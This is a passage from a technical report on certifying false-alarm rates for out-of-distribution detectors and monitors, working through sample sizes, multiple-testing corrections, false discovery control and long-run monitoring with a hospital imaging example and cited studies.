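| 913 | 4.6 | 5th highest | 0.55% |
| 1,568 | 7.8 | 10th highest | 0.64% |
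| 6,000 | 30 | 48th highest | 0.80% |
| 9,999 | 50 | 84th highest | 0.84% |

A week's images nearly double the share of the budget that the hospital can use, but progress is slow after that because the relative margin shrinks only with the square root of nα. Quality engineers faced the same trade-off long ago. R. L. Kirkpatrick, a statistician at the manufacturer Bendix, published tables of sample sizes for which the share of the population inside the limits would probably fall within a chosen distance on either side of its target. A sample chosen this way protects the user from limits that are too wide as well as too narrow.

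Some developers rely on a rule of thumb instead. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector for AI-generated ideas in long-form writing, sets a threshold only where the calibration data should contain at least 25 false positives. With 80,000 human-written documents, 10,000 in each format, this permits targets down to about 0.03% overall and 0.25% within a format. For a 1% target, the rule would require 2,500 images. The rule keeps the threshold reasonably stable but doesn't certify the target. With the threshold at the conventional 25th-highest score, 5% of calibration sets would give a true false-positive rate above about 1.35%. To certify 1% with 2,500 images, the hospital would have to use the 17th-highest score.

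Even 10,000 cases leave considerable uncertainty when the target false-alarm rate is very low. *FARE* sets its threshold for a 0.1% target at the tenth-highest of 10,000 scores, which gives the true rate a central 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171% and a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.157%. For its 0.5% target, it uses the 50th-highest score, and the upper limit is 0.621%. Certifying the 0.1% and 0.5% targets at 95% confidence would require thresholds at the 5th- and 39th-highest scores, respectively.

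A hospital could use fewer images by assuming a shape for the score distribution. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, 30 images would be enough to certify a 1% false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, with a threshold about 3.06 standard deviations above the sample mean. Zamzmi and colleagues' three-sigma rule failed on CT slices, which shows how risky this assumption is. The rank procedure needs ten times as many images because it makes no assumption about the extreme scores, which set off alarms.

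### Why simpler formulas require far more images

Suppose the hospital relaxes its budget to 5% but wants to use most of it, with an average false-alarm rate near 4%. By the exact binomial calculation, about 1,100 images are enough. With that many, the 43rd-highest score qualifies as the threshold and gives an average rate of 3.9%.

Textbook inequalities give much larger numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent values between 0 and 1 falls more than t below its expected value to exp(−2nt²). Applied to the count of calibration images in the top α of the population, it leads to

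n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²),

where t is the margin between the certified ceiling and the share of calibration scores above the threshold. For t = 1 percentage point and δ = 5%, n is about 15,000.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the share of calibration scores above a threshold is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the population share for all thresholds at once. A margin of one percentage point then takes about 18,400 images. The extra 3,400 come from the 2 inside the logarithm, which covers errors in both directions, although a false-alarm certificate needs protection in only one.

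Most of the gap between 1,100 and 15,000 has the same cause as the looseness of Vovk's simpler bound. Hoeffding's formula allows for the variance of an event with probability one half, which is about five times that of a 5% event. It also replaces the exact tail probability with a larger but simpler exponential, which raises the required number of cases by roughly another factor of two.

Under the original 1% budget, the hospital needs about 6,000 images to operate at an average of 0.8% by the exact calculation. By Hoeffding's formula it needs about 374,000, which is more than five years of readings.

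A developer who uses a general-purpose inequality may conclude that certification is impractical when it isn't. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes one such inequality, the DKW bound, for setting a single threshold on a detector of unsafe language-model inputs. The paper presents this as a possible deployment procedure and did not use it in its experiments. The result is sound, and it allows ties if the threshold comparison is strict. But with 299 calibration cases the bound's margin is 7.9 percentage points, so even a threshold above every calibration score would have a certified ceiling of 7.9%. The exact calculation certifies a ceiling of 1% from the same scores.

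In return, the DKW bound lets a user choose among many thresholds after seeing the data. A hospital that uses one rank fixed in advance doesn't need that freedom. Bates and colleagues find the bound unattractive even for alarms that do need to cover many thresholds, because it adds the same correction at every threshold and overwhelms the small rates that matter most.

### Testing a threshold that is already fixed

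A manufacturer may deliver an alarm with its threshold already set. The hospital can then run it on n ordinary images that weren't used to set the threshold and count the alarms, x. If the images are independent, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate. This limit is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer alarms is 5%. At any higher rate, that probability would be lower.

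With no alarms, the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n), so a hospital again needs 299 images to certify 1%. It needs 473 images if one alarm occurs and 913 if four occur. These numbers match those in the table of thresholds, which is consistent with Vovk's observation about calibration and testing.

*MEMSAD* (2026), which describes a detector for malicious entries in the stored memory of AI agents, uses Clopper–Pearson limits for the detector's false-positive rate. With no false alarms among 1,000 harmless cases, the two-sided 95% interval is 0 to 0.4%. Half of its 5% error allowance covers the chance that the true rate lies below the interval. A hospital that needs only an upper limit can use the one-sided 95% limit, which is 0.3%.

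A hospital that tests somebody else's threshold can fail by bad luck, whereas one that calibrates its own on 299 images always obtains a certificate, because it can place the threshold at the highest score. If the true alarm rate is 1/300, well under the budget, a test that allows no alarms in 299 images passes with a probability of only 37%. That probability rises to about 81% with 913 images and up to four alarms allowed, and to about 96% with 1,568 images and up to nine. The hospital has to fix the size of the test beforehand, because repeating a failed test on new images until one succeeds would invalidate the stated confidence.

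### Calibration with 150 images in industrial inspection

In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (August 2026), Jie Deng tried the rank procedure on photographs of manufactured surfaces, using 150 images of defect-free products for each calibration. At 95% confidence, the lowest false-alarm ceiling that 150 images can support is 1.98%. Even with the alarm threshold set at the highest calibration score, confidence is only 77.85% for a 1% ceiling and 13.94% for a 0.1% ceiling.

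Deng therefore chose a 10% budget, for which the ninth-highest score qualifies with 96.9% confidence. The main experiment tested three detectors on three types of optical imaging, with three random data splits for each combination. On 200 separate normal images per split, the average false-alarm rates for the nine combinations ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%.

The procedure should produce rates this far below 10%, so they need not mean that the detectors were unusually well behaved or the mathematics loose. A threshold set at the ninth-highest of 150 scores has an expected false-alarm rate of 9/151, or 6.0%. With so few images, the expected rate has to be that far below 10% to give 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 10%.

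Detection rates varied much more between splits than false-alarm rates did. One detector caught 45.5% of small defects in one split and 87.9% in another. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks defective images above normal ones, varied by only about 0.006. A good ranking score is therefore a poor predictor of how many defects an alarm will catch when a handful of extreme images determine the threshold.

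Deng repeated the procedure on photographs of magnetic tiles, with two detectors and three splits. Five of the six measured false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 9.2%. The sixth was 12.3%, or 97 alarms on 786 normal images, with a 95% interval from 10.2% to 14.8%. Random error in the test is unlikely to explain the whole excess, so the true rate at that threshold was probably above 10%.

One such failure doesn't contradict the guarantee. Each calibration had a 3.1% chance of producing a true rate above 10%, and Deng carried out 33 of them across the two experiments, so about one failure was expected. Other failures could be hidden in the main experiment, where the published rates are averages over three splits. The tile images may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, since their file names contain groups that Deng could not match to production batches. Deng could detect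 the failure only because 786 other normal images were available for testing.

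## What does it cost to search over thresholds, combine scores or test many inputs?

A certificate for the fifth-highest of 999 scores assumes that the hospital would have used that score as its threshold regardless of the data. In practice, people compare several scoring methods, try several thresholds and keep the rule that looks best. That rule is often one whose false-alarm rate the calibration set understates by chance.

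Suppose a manufacturer offers ten alarms with frozen thresholds. The hospital runs all ten on the same 299 ordinary images and buys one that stays silent. An alarm whose actual false-alarm rate is just above 1% has a 5% chance of staying silent on all 299. If all ten alarms have such a rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Alarms built on similar scores tend to err on the same images, which lowers that chance, but the hospital can no longer claim 95% confidence that the alarm it bought has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

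### A bound that covers every threshold

For a single score, Bates and colleagues remove the problem by bounding the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once. The true rate at the i-th highest calibration score is the i-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, U₍ᵢ₎. They look for limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

P( U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁ and U₍₂₎ ≤ b₂ and … and U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If all these inequalities hold, the hospital can look at the scores, pick any rank i and still have a false-alarm rate of at most bᵢ. The user can also correct the conformal p-value by reporting bᵢ wherever the ordinary formula gives i/(n + 1).

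Many sequences of limits satisfy the condition, and they differ in where they are tight. The DKW inequality adds the same margin at every rank. The generalised Simes inequality, from multiple testing theory, gives tight limits for the highest scores and very loose ones for the lower half, where nobody would place an alarm threshold. The table compares them for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the example from Bates and colleagues.

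| | Threshold at the highest score | Threshold at the 25th-highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-alarm rate | 0.10% | 2.5% |
| 90% limit for one preset rank | 0.23% | 3.15% |
| 90% limit for all ranks, Simes | 0.46% | 3.77% |
| 90% limit for all ranks, DKW | 3.97% | 6.37% |

So a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038 under the Simes adjustment. Most of that increase pays for the guarantee on one calibration set, and the freedom to choose among ranks adds only about 0.6 percentage points. (Bates and colleagues put the DKW limit for the highest score above 10%, but their formula gives 4.0%.)

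For the hospital's 1% budget at 95% confidence, the Simes limits require about 600 images before any threshold qualifies, twice the minimum for a preset rank. With 1,000 images, the lowest threshold the hospital can use is the third-highest score instead of the fifth-highest, which lowers the average false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.3%.

The Simes adjustment becomes needlessly conservative in large samples. The form that Bates and colleagues recommend leaves at least a quarter of the allowed false-alarm rate unused, however many calibration cases there are. Their Monte Carlo adjustment avoids this by taking, at each rank, the lower of the Simes limit and a second limit derived from large-sample theory. It simulates many sets of uniform random numbers and tunes the second limit so that all the inequalities hold together in a share 1 − δ of the simulations. This takes a few seconds on a personal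 computer with 10,000 calibration cases. The resulting limit is practically the same as the Simes limit at the highest scores and tighter at lower ones.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, applied these limits to published benchmark scores. Benchmarks usually rank detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which combines detection and false-alarm rates over all thresholds, so a bound for one threshold is not enough. Novello and colleagues replaced each measured false-alarm rate with its Monte Carlo upper limit at δ = 1% and recomputed the area. On OpenOOD, a benchmark of image detectors, most scores fell by one to two percentage points. The area for a nearest-neighbour detector for small photographs fell from 90.7% to 89.7% on images that resembled the training classes but belonged to none of them.

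A correction of this size matters because developers often claim progress on such benchmarks from gains of a fraction of a point. But it lowers all detectors' results by similar amounts, so it can't be used to tell which rankings are wrong. It also doesn't adjust the measured detection rates, which come from finite samples too. On ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection data sets, many of the test sets are much smaller, and the corrections were larger and more variable.

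### Testing a list of candidate rules

The limits above cover all thresholds on one score. A hospital that also wants to choose between scores, or between rules with several settings, can use Learn-then-Test. The hospital lists K candidate rules before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate at failure probability δ/K, and it keeps the candidates whose limit is at most α. Each candidate whose true error rate exceeds α then has at most a δ/K chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ, and the hospital can choose freely among the candidates that pass. This division of δ, called the Bonferroni correction, is valid however strongly the candidates depend on each other.

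The number of calibration images needed grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of candidates. At a 1% false-alarm budget and 95% confidence, a candidate that raises no false alarms needs 299 images if it is the only one, 528 if one of ten and 974 if one of 885.

The hospital can search over thresholds without weakening its guarantee if it keeps to one score and one budget. In a method called fixed-sequence testing, it fixes a list of thresholds, tests them from the strictest downwards, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The method works well for an out-of-distribution alarm because the hospital tests every threshold on the same n images, and the strictest thresholds, which raise the fewest alarms, pass most easily.

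### A clinical test: silencing alarms in intensive care

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured the loss from searching on real clinical data. Their system certifies the suppression of bedside alarms. It is the nearest clinical case of a finite-sample certificate for alarms, though it is not an out-of-distribution alarm.

The study used 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, from monitors in three US hospitals. Experts had judged 1,441 genuine and 3,596, or 71%, false. A neural network uses the heart and pulse signals before each alarm to estimate the probability that the alarm is genuine, and it also scores the signals' reliability. The system suppresses an alarm if the probability is low enough and the reliability high enough, retains it if the probability is high, and otherwise defers it for review.

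The certificate limits, with 95% confidence, the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine. Clinicians would probably want to know the share of genuine alarms that the system suppresses, which can be very different. In the main experiment, the system suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms with a 5% budget and 690 (16%) with a 10% budget. The 4,323 are 1,441 alarms counted three times, once for each random seed Syed and Yasaei used in training. The certificate still held in aggregate at the 10% budget, because the 690 genuine alarms were only 6.8% of the 10,138 that the system suppressed.

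Syed and Yasaei compared 59 candidate thresholds on the probability alone with 885 candidate rules that combined each of these with one of 15 thresholds on reliability. They ran the main experiment 15 times, using five divisions of the data and three seeds, and repeated it three times on the benchmark's official split. In pooled calibration, they chose and certified a rule on the same sample of roughly 1,600 alarms, as Learn-then-Test allows. In held-out calibration, they chose the rule on one half of the sample and certified it on the other.

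| Data and budget | Candidates | Certified, pooled | Certified, held-out | False alarms suppressed (pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 5% | 885 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 37.7% |
| Main experiment, 5% | 59 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 57.3% |
| Main experiment, 10% | 885 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 87.6% |
| Main experiment, 10% | 59 | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 88.9% |
| Official split, 5% | 885 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 70.4% |
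| Official split, 5% | 59 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 74.8% |
| Official split, 10% | 885 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 87.4% |
| Official split, 10% | 59 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 87.4% |

At a 2% budget, only one run passed, a pooled run on the official split. The best results at a 5% budget are clinically interesting. On the official test set of 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine, the system with 59 candidates suppressed between 256 and 265 alarms per run, of which one to three were genuine.

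The longer list did worse at 5% because the reliability score didn't help to find better rules, even on data that Syed and Yasaei had deliberately degraded, and because each added candidate made the test stricter for all the others. If a rule is the only candidate and has suppressed no genuine alarms, it passes the 5% test once it has suppressed 59 alarms. It needs 138 if it is one of 59 candidates, and 191 if it is one of 885. Rules that have suppressed a few genuine alarms need many more.

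A very short list of thresholds also works poorly, because it is likely to miss the narrow range that would pass. With held-out calibration at a 5% budget, a list of three thresholds certified one run out of 15, while lists of eight, 30 and 59 certified six, seven and six. Syed and Yasaei then used the selection half of the data to choose the list as well, which raised the count to eight. They call this finding exploratory because they devised the rule after seeing the long list fail. At a 10% budget, the same rule certified ten runs, while the fixed list of 885 certified 12.

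With a correction for testing multiple candidate thresholds, the error on new data stayed within the 5% budget in all 14 certified runs of the main experiment. With an exact upper limit but no correction, it stayed within budget in 11 of 14. Choosing the largest of the 59 thresholds whose observed error was within 5% suppressed 82.8% of false alarms, but the error on new data stayed within 5% in only 5 of 15 runs. These errors were measured on finite test sets, but the pattern is consistent with the theory.

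Fixed-sequence testing would have avoided the correction, but it fails here because it starts with the strictest threshold, which suppressed no alarms in 15 of 18 runs. Those runs provide no evidence about the error among suppressed alarms, so the sequence would stop at its first step. This problem doesn't affect an out-of-distribution alarm.

Syed and Yasaei also projected how many labelled alarms each budget would need before every run passed.

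| Budget | Main experiment, 885 candidates | Main experiment, 59 candidates | Official split, 885 candidates | Official split, 59 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 8,000 | never | over 8,000 | over 8,000 |
| 2% | over 8,000 | over 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 10% | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

"Never" means the observed error already exceeds 1% at the smallest useful sample, so only a better model would help. The other figures are projections from the observed scores, and a new sample of the stated size could still fail. They also assume that alarms are independent, although many come from the same recording. The difference between the two experiments, which used different versions of the model and its inputs, suggests that a model with cleaner separation can save more labels than a shorter list.

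### Combining several scores

No single score detects every kind of foreign image. On one network, for example, Magesh and colleagues found that the features of layers 2, 3 and 5 detected foreign photographs from three data sets but not house numbers, while layer 4 detected the house numbers but not the other three sets. Adding raw scores is risky because a high value on one can cancel a low value on another. Magesh and colleagues therefore convert each of K scores to a conformal p-value and flag the image if the p-values, taken together, are small enough.

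The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the image if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

One extremely small p-value is enough to raise the alarm, and so are several moderately small ones. Dividing by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K controls the false-alarm rate however the scores depend on each other. This is necessary because all K scores come from the same image and tend to rise together in ways that nobody can specify in advance. The factor 1 + ε adds a safety margin because the calibration set is finite.

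The margin is sufficient only if the calibration set is large enough. At each cut-off, the true false-alarm rate for one score follows the Beta law, and the set must be large enough that this rate exceeds 1 + ε times its expected value with probability at most δ/K². With K scores and K cut-offs, these K² probabilities add up to at most δ. The combined alarm then has a false-alarm rate of at most α, with confidence 1 − δ, for the calibration set in hand.

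This requires many calibration images when the allowed false-alarm rate is low. With 11 scores, α = 1%, δ = 5% and ε = 1, the condition requires about 120,000 images, or 600 days of reading at the example hospital. A larger ε lowers the requirement to about 26,000 at best, but makes the cut-offs stricter. Magesh and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images and compared detection at a 10% false-alarm rate. Even at that rate, 11 scores need about 12,000 images with ε = 1, although ε = 2.7 would lower the requirement to under 5,000.

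On one network trained on small photographs, the combination of 11 scores caught 97% to 98% of foreign images from each of four data sets. The best single type of score caught 92% to 96%, and the energy score caught 73% to 81%. The main gain is consistency, which helps a hospital that doesn't know what kind of foreign image will arrive.

A simpler rule would need fewer images, about 5,900. The hospital could give each of the 11 scores its own threshold, with a false-alarm rate of at most α/11 and a failure probability of δ/11, and flag an image when any score exceeds its threshold. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most α, with a failure probability of at most δ, however the scores depend on each other. This rule is more sensitive when a single score stands out, but less sensitive when several scores are each slightly unusual.

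Reehorst and Schniter avoid the multiplication by merging all the scores into one number and setting a single certified threshold on it, which they find by a bisection search on the Beta law. The minimum at a 1% false-alarm budget and 95% confidence stays at 299 calibration images, however many scores are merged. The merging rule must not use the calibration images. Their rule ranks each score among the training images, converts the rank to a value on a bell curve, and adds up the squares of the values on the "unusual" side. Values on the other side count only weakly, so they cannot cancel much. The rule treats the scores as independent, which they are not. This can affect how well the alarm detects foreign images, but not the false-alarm guarantee, which comes from calibrating the merged number.

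They also compared ways of merging 24 scores. When the ordinary images were photographs in ten classes, their method reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.968, against 0.967 for Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, and 0.956 for a rule of the type Magesh and colleagues use. The two teams used different scores and networks, and the area under the curve averages over all thresholds, so it is weak evidence about detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Still, merging first needs far fewer calibration images and shows no loss of detection in this comparison, so it looks like the better default for a hospital.

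### Many inputs, one calibration set

A hospital may want to test whether a whole batch of images is out of distribution, or to list suspicious images each day. Both tasks use many p-values computed from the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new image will appear slightly more anomalous than it is.

Fisher's test asks whether all m images in a batch are ordinary. It adds up −2 ln p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This would give 5% false alarms if the p-values were independent, but their small correlation adds up over thousands of pairs. Bates and colleagues prove that for large samples the false-alarm probability approaches

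P( Z > 1.645 / √(1 + γ) ),

where Z follows a standard bell curve and γ is the number of test cases per calibration case. With three test cases per calibration case, it is 20.5% instead of 5%, and as γ grows it approaches 50%.

These are averages over calibration sets. At γ = 3, the false-alarm probability is about 72% or higher for the worst 10% of calibration sets. The hospital would reach γ = 3 by testing 15 days of images together against 999 calibration images. If it tested a single day's 200 images, the false-alarm probability would be 6.7% on average and 14% or higher for the worst 10% of calibration sets.

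Bates and colleagues correct the test by shifting and rescaling the total to allow for the extra variance, which restores the 5% false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets. For a guarantee on its particular calibration set, a hospital can use the adjusted p-values bᵢ in the test. The p-values of different images are independent once the calibration set is fixed, so with probability at least 1 − δ any test that relies on independence is valid, though the adjustment makes the test more cautious. A hospital that repeats the test every day also has to account for the repetition, which no batch correction does.

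For a list of suspicious images, the relevant error is usually the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged images that are ordinary, with the share counted as zero when no images are flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate by sorting the m p-values, finding the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flagging the r images with the smallest p-values.

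Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over calibration sets, even when the p-values share calibration data. The p-values of ordinary images are then positively dependent, so a small value for one makes small values for the others more likely, but the procedure tolerates this kind of dependence. The same bound holds for Storey's refinement, which estimates the share of ordinary images in the batch and flags more images when that share is low. Magesh and colleagues point out that the proof covers p-values from different images, not from several scores of one image, which is why their procedure needs the extra divisor.

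When there are no foreign images, a limit on the false discovery rate limits how often the procedure flags anything at all. Suppose the hospital applies the procedure to each day's 200 images with α = 10%. On a day without foreign images every flag is false, so the procedure may flag anything on at most 10% of such days, on average over calibration sets. The single-image alarm, with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, would flag at least one image on 87% of them. The stricter limit requires more calibration data. For the procedure to flag one image alone, that image's p-value must be at most 0.1/200, which requires at least 1,999 calibration images. With 999, the procedure could flag nothing unless at least two images scored higher than the entire calibration set.

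*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) tries to recover some of this lost sensitivity by using side information, such as an input's time or group. The method pairs every test input with a "mirror" case known to be ordinary, computes a p-value for both, and divides both p-values by a weight that is larger where outliers seem more common. At any cut-off, it estimates how many of the flagged inputs are ordinary by counting the mirror cases whose weighted p-value is below the cut-off and smaller than that of the paired test input. The weights can depend on the test data as long as swapping a test input with its mirror case does not change them.

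The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets, and the method suits large batches with many outliers. Its estimate adds one to the number of mirror cases, so at α = 10% it flags either no inputs or at least ten. A hospital that expects one or two outlier images a day would therefore get no list. A batch of 200 images also needs 200 additional ordinary images as mirrors.

### How many issued certificates are wrong?

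A procedure that tests a fixed rule does not always certify it. Readers normally see only the certificates issued, and δ does not limit the share of those that are wrong.

Suppose 1,000 alarms are each tested on 299 ordinary images and pass only if they raise no false alarms. 900 of them have a true false-alarm rate just above the 1% limit, and the other 100 have a rate of 0.1%. About 45 of the unacceptable alarms pass by luck, along with about 74 of the good ones. So about 38% of the certificates issued are wrong, even though each unacceptable alarm had at most a 5% chance of passing.

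The guarantee limits the probability that a procedure issues a certificate *and* the certificate is wrong. Dividing by the probability of issuing one gives

P( wrong | certified ) ≤ δ / P( certified ).

In the example, the test certifies about 12% of alarms, so the bound is 42%. If the test certifies a smaller fraction of alarms than δ, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured this effect in training simulated robots from recorded behaviour. Their procedure selects recordings that look safe, then uses 200 labelled recordings to try to certify that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, with δ = 10%. It applies fixed-sequence testing, starting with the strictest selection, and issues no certificate if the first test fails. In the main experiments, it issued certificates on only four of 15 tasks.

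To check the guarantee, they redrew the calibration sample 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. The probability of issuing a wrong certificate never exceeded 7.8%, within the promised 10%. But on a task with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. More than 25% of the safest-looking recordings on that task were unsafe, so only a misleading sample could pass. Haroon and Fleming prove that when no selection on the list meets the target, and any certificate would therefore be false, the chance of issuing one is at most δ for any number of labels.

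They recommend reporting the estimated probability of certification next to the certificate. This probability depends only on how many recordings pass the strictest threshold and how many of those are unsafe, and the calibration sample provides estimates of both. On one navigation task, 200 labels gave a 66% chance of a certificate, so at most about 15% of the certificates issued would be wrong. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 360 labels and lower the bound to 11%.

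A hospital that sets its own threshold at a preset rank avoids this problem, because with enough images it always obtains a certificate and the bound equals δ. The problem returns if the hospital calibrates several times and reports only the result it prefers, or if a manufacturer submits many alarms and publishes only those that passed.

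## How can false alarms be bounded when the alarm watches a stream for months?

Suppose the hospital compares each day's 200 images with its reference set and allows each comparison a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Over a year, the hospital should expect about 18 false alarms.

Daily tests that share one reference set are independent only if that set is treated as fixed, and the true daily false-alarm rate then depends on the set. Averaged over reference sets, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is somewhat below 78.5%, but the expected number of false alarms is still 1.5.

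### Three promises about a long run

A per-test rate limits how often a single comparison gives a false alarm. It suits a check that the hospital runs once, such as an acceptance test after installing a scanner, or a repeated check whose false alarms take so little work to handle that one or two a month don't matter.

The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. Independent daily tests at 5% have an ARL of 20 days. The ARL suits a monitor that staff reset after each alarm, when a false alarm takes an hour to investigate. It is a poor guide to when the first false alarm will come. With independent daily tests and an ARL of 365 days, the chance of a false alarm within the first year is 63%. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) warn in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a procedure with a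 long ARL can still have a substantial probability of stopping early. For example, a monitor that gave its first false alarm on day 1 half of the time, and on day 2,000 the other half, would have an ARL of about 1,000 days.

The strictest guarantee is a bound α on the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. It suits an alarm that leads to a drastic step, such as taking the model out of use. With α below 1, the average run length (ARL), which is the expected time to a false alarm, must be infinite because the monitor has a positive chance of never raising one.

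For a fixed period, the hospital can get the strict bound with a Bonferroni correction. If it runs thirty tests, each with a 0.17% chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 5%. An open-ended period needs either daily false-alarm allowances that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum or a method built for continuous monitoring.

### Comparing a batch with the reference set

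The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to compare two samples. For every possible score, it computes the share of reference images and the share of the day's images at or below that score. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 999 reference images and 200 new ones, a gap of about 10.5 percentage points triggers an alarm at the 5% level.

A new scanner that shifts most scores slightly can produce such a gap, but two lateral views among 200 images change the daily share by at most one percentage point, which is too little. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose treating clinical monitoring as a set of two-sample tests. They recommend the Anderson–Darling test over KS when rare events matter, because it better detects differences in the tails. All the tests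 they list assume that the cases within each sample are independent.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms from several detectors over simulated 30-day periods. The data were about 30,000 records with 14 features from a standard income data set. Each daily batch came from the same distribution as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of alarm days over five random seeds.

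| Batch size | Population stability index | Adversarial validation | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, sorts the values of a feature into ten bins and adds up the differences between the batch and the reference. Singh used the customary alarm threshold of 0.2 for every batch size. Under large-sample theory, the average PSI of one feature without drift is about 9/n for a batch of n cases. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, almost at the threshold, but only 0.045 for a batch of 200. A fixed threshold therefore gives a very different false-alarm rate at a small clinic than at a large one. Adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell the batch from the reference, has a milder form of the same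 problem.

The KS counts are harder to interpret. A single test at 5% should give 1.5 alarm days in 30, and 14 independent tests without a correction would give about 15, but Singh reports at most 0.4. Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with reducing false alarms, yet the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the software may have corrected for the number of features in both cases. A kernel-based test called maximum mean discrepancy also had at most 0.4 alarm days, but it almost never detected the drift that Singh later added to the age feature.

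### Adding up small deviations

A daily test forgets yesterday's evidence. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Zamzmi and colleagues used in their simulated clinic, carries it forward. The hospital could apply one to the number of images, X, that set off the single-image alarm each day. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, X averages 2. The chart starts at zero and updates a running total S each day:

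S = max(0, previous S + X − 3).

Subtracting 3, slightly more than the expected 2, brings the total back to zero on ordinary days. The drift alarm goes off when S reaches 5. In the following run, a new scanner comes into use on day 6.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

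The alarm goes off on day 9, although no single day was remarkable.

If the images are independent and the true rate is exactly 1%, this chart has an ARL of about 197 days. If the rate doubles to 2%, the chart takes about five days on average to detect the change. A simpler rule, which goes off on any day with seven or more flagged images, has a similar ARL of 233 days but takes about nine days to detect the doubling.

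These figures depend heavily on the true false-alarm rate, which the hospital doesn't know. If the rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, the chart's ARL drops from 197 days to 15. With 999 calibration images and the conventional threshold at the tenth-highest score, about 7% of calibration sets give a rate of 1.5% or more. The certified threshold, at the fifth-highest score, removes most of this risk. It keeps the rate at or below 1% with 97% confidence, and a lower rate only lengthens the run, so the hospital can claim an ARL of at least 197 days with the same confidence. The certified threshold also makes the chart less sensitive. It flags about one ordinary image a day on average, and the daily number would have to rise to four before the chart reacted within about five days.

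Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar sensitivity in a CUSUM chart that tracks differences in error rates between patient groups, using 16 simulated disease-prediction tasks. Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations lengthened the average run between false alarms from 10 to 52 monitoring windows but delayed detection. At their reference threshold, false alarms and missed shifts depended far more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. The 27 false alarms and seven of the eight missed shifts came from different cohorts. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one cohort's quiet period does not transfer to another. All the data are synthetic, so the run lengths can't be applied to real hospitals, but the failure to transfer is expected when the baseline sample is limited.

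### Betting against ordinary data

A conformal test martingale gives the strict bound without assuming a false-alarm rate or a score distribution. It models monitoring as a gambling game that is fair as long as the data distribution doesn't change.

The monitor first converts each new score to a conformal p-value by ranking it among all scores seen so far, including the calibration scores, and breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are independent because the order of the earlier scores does not help predict the next score's rank.

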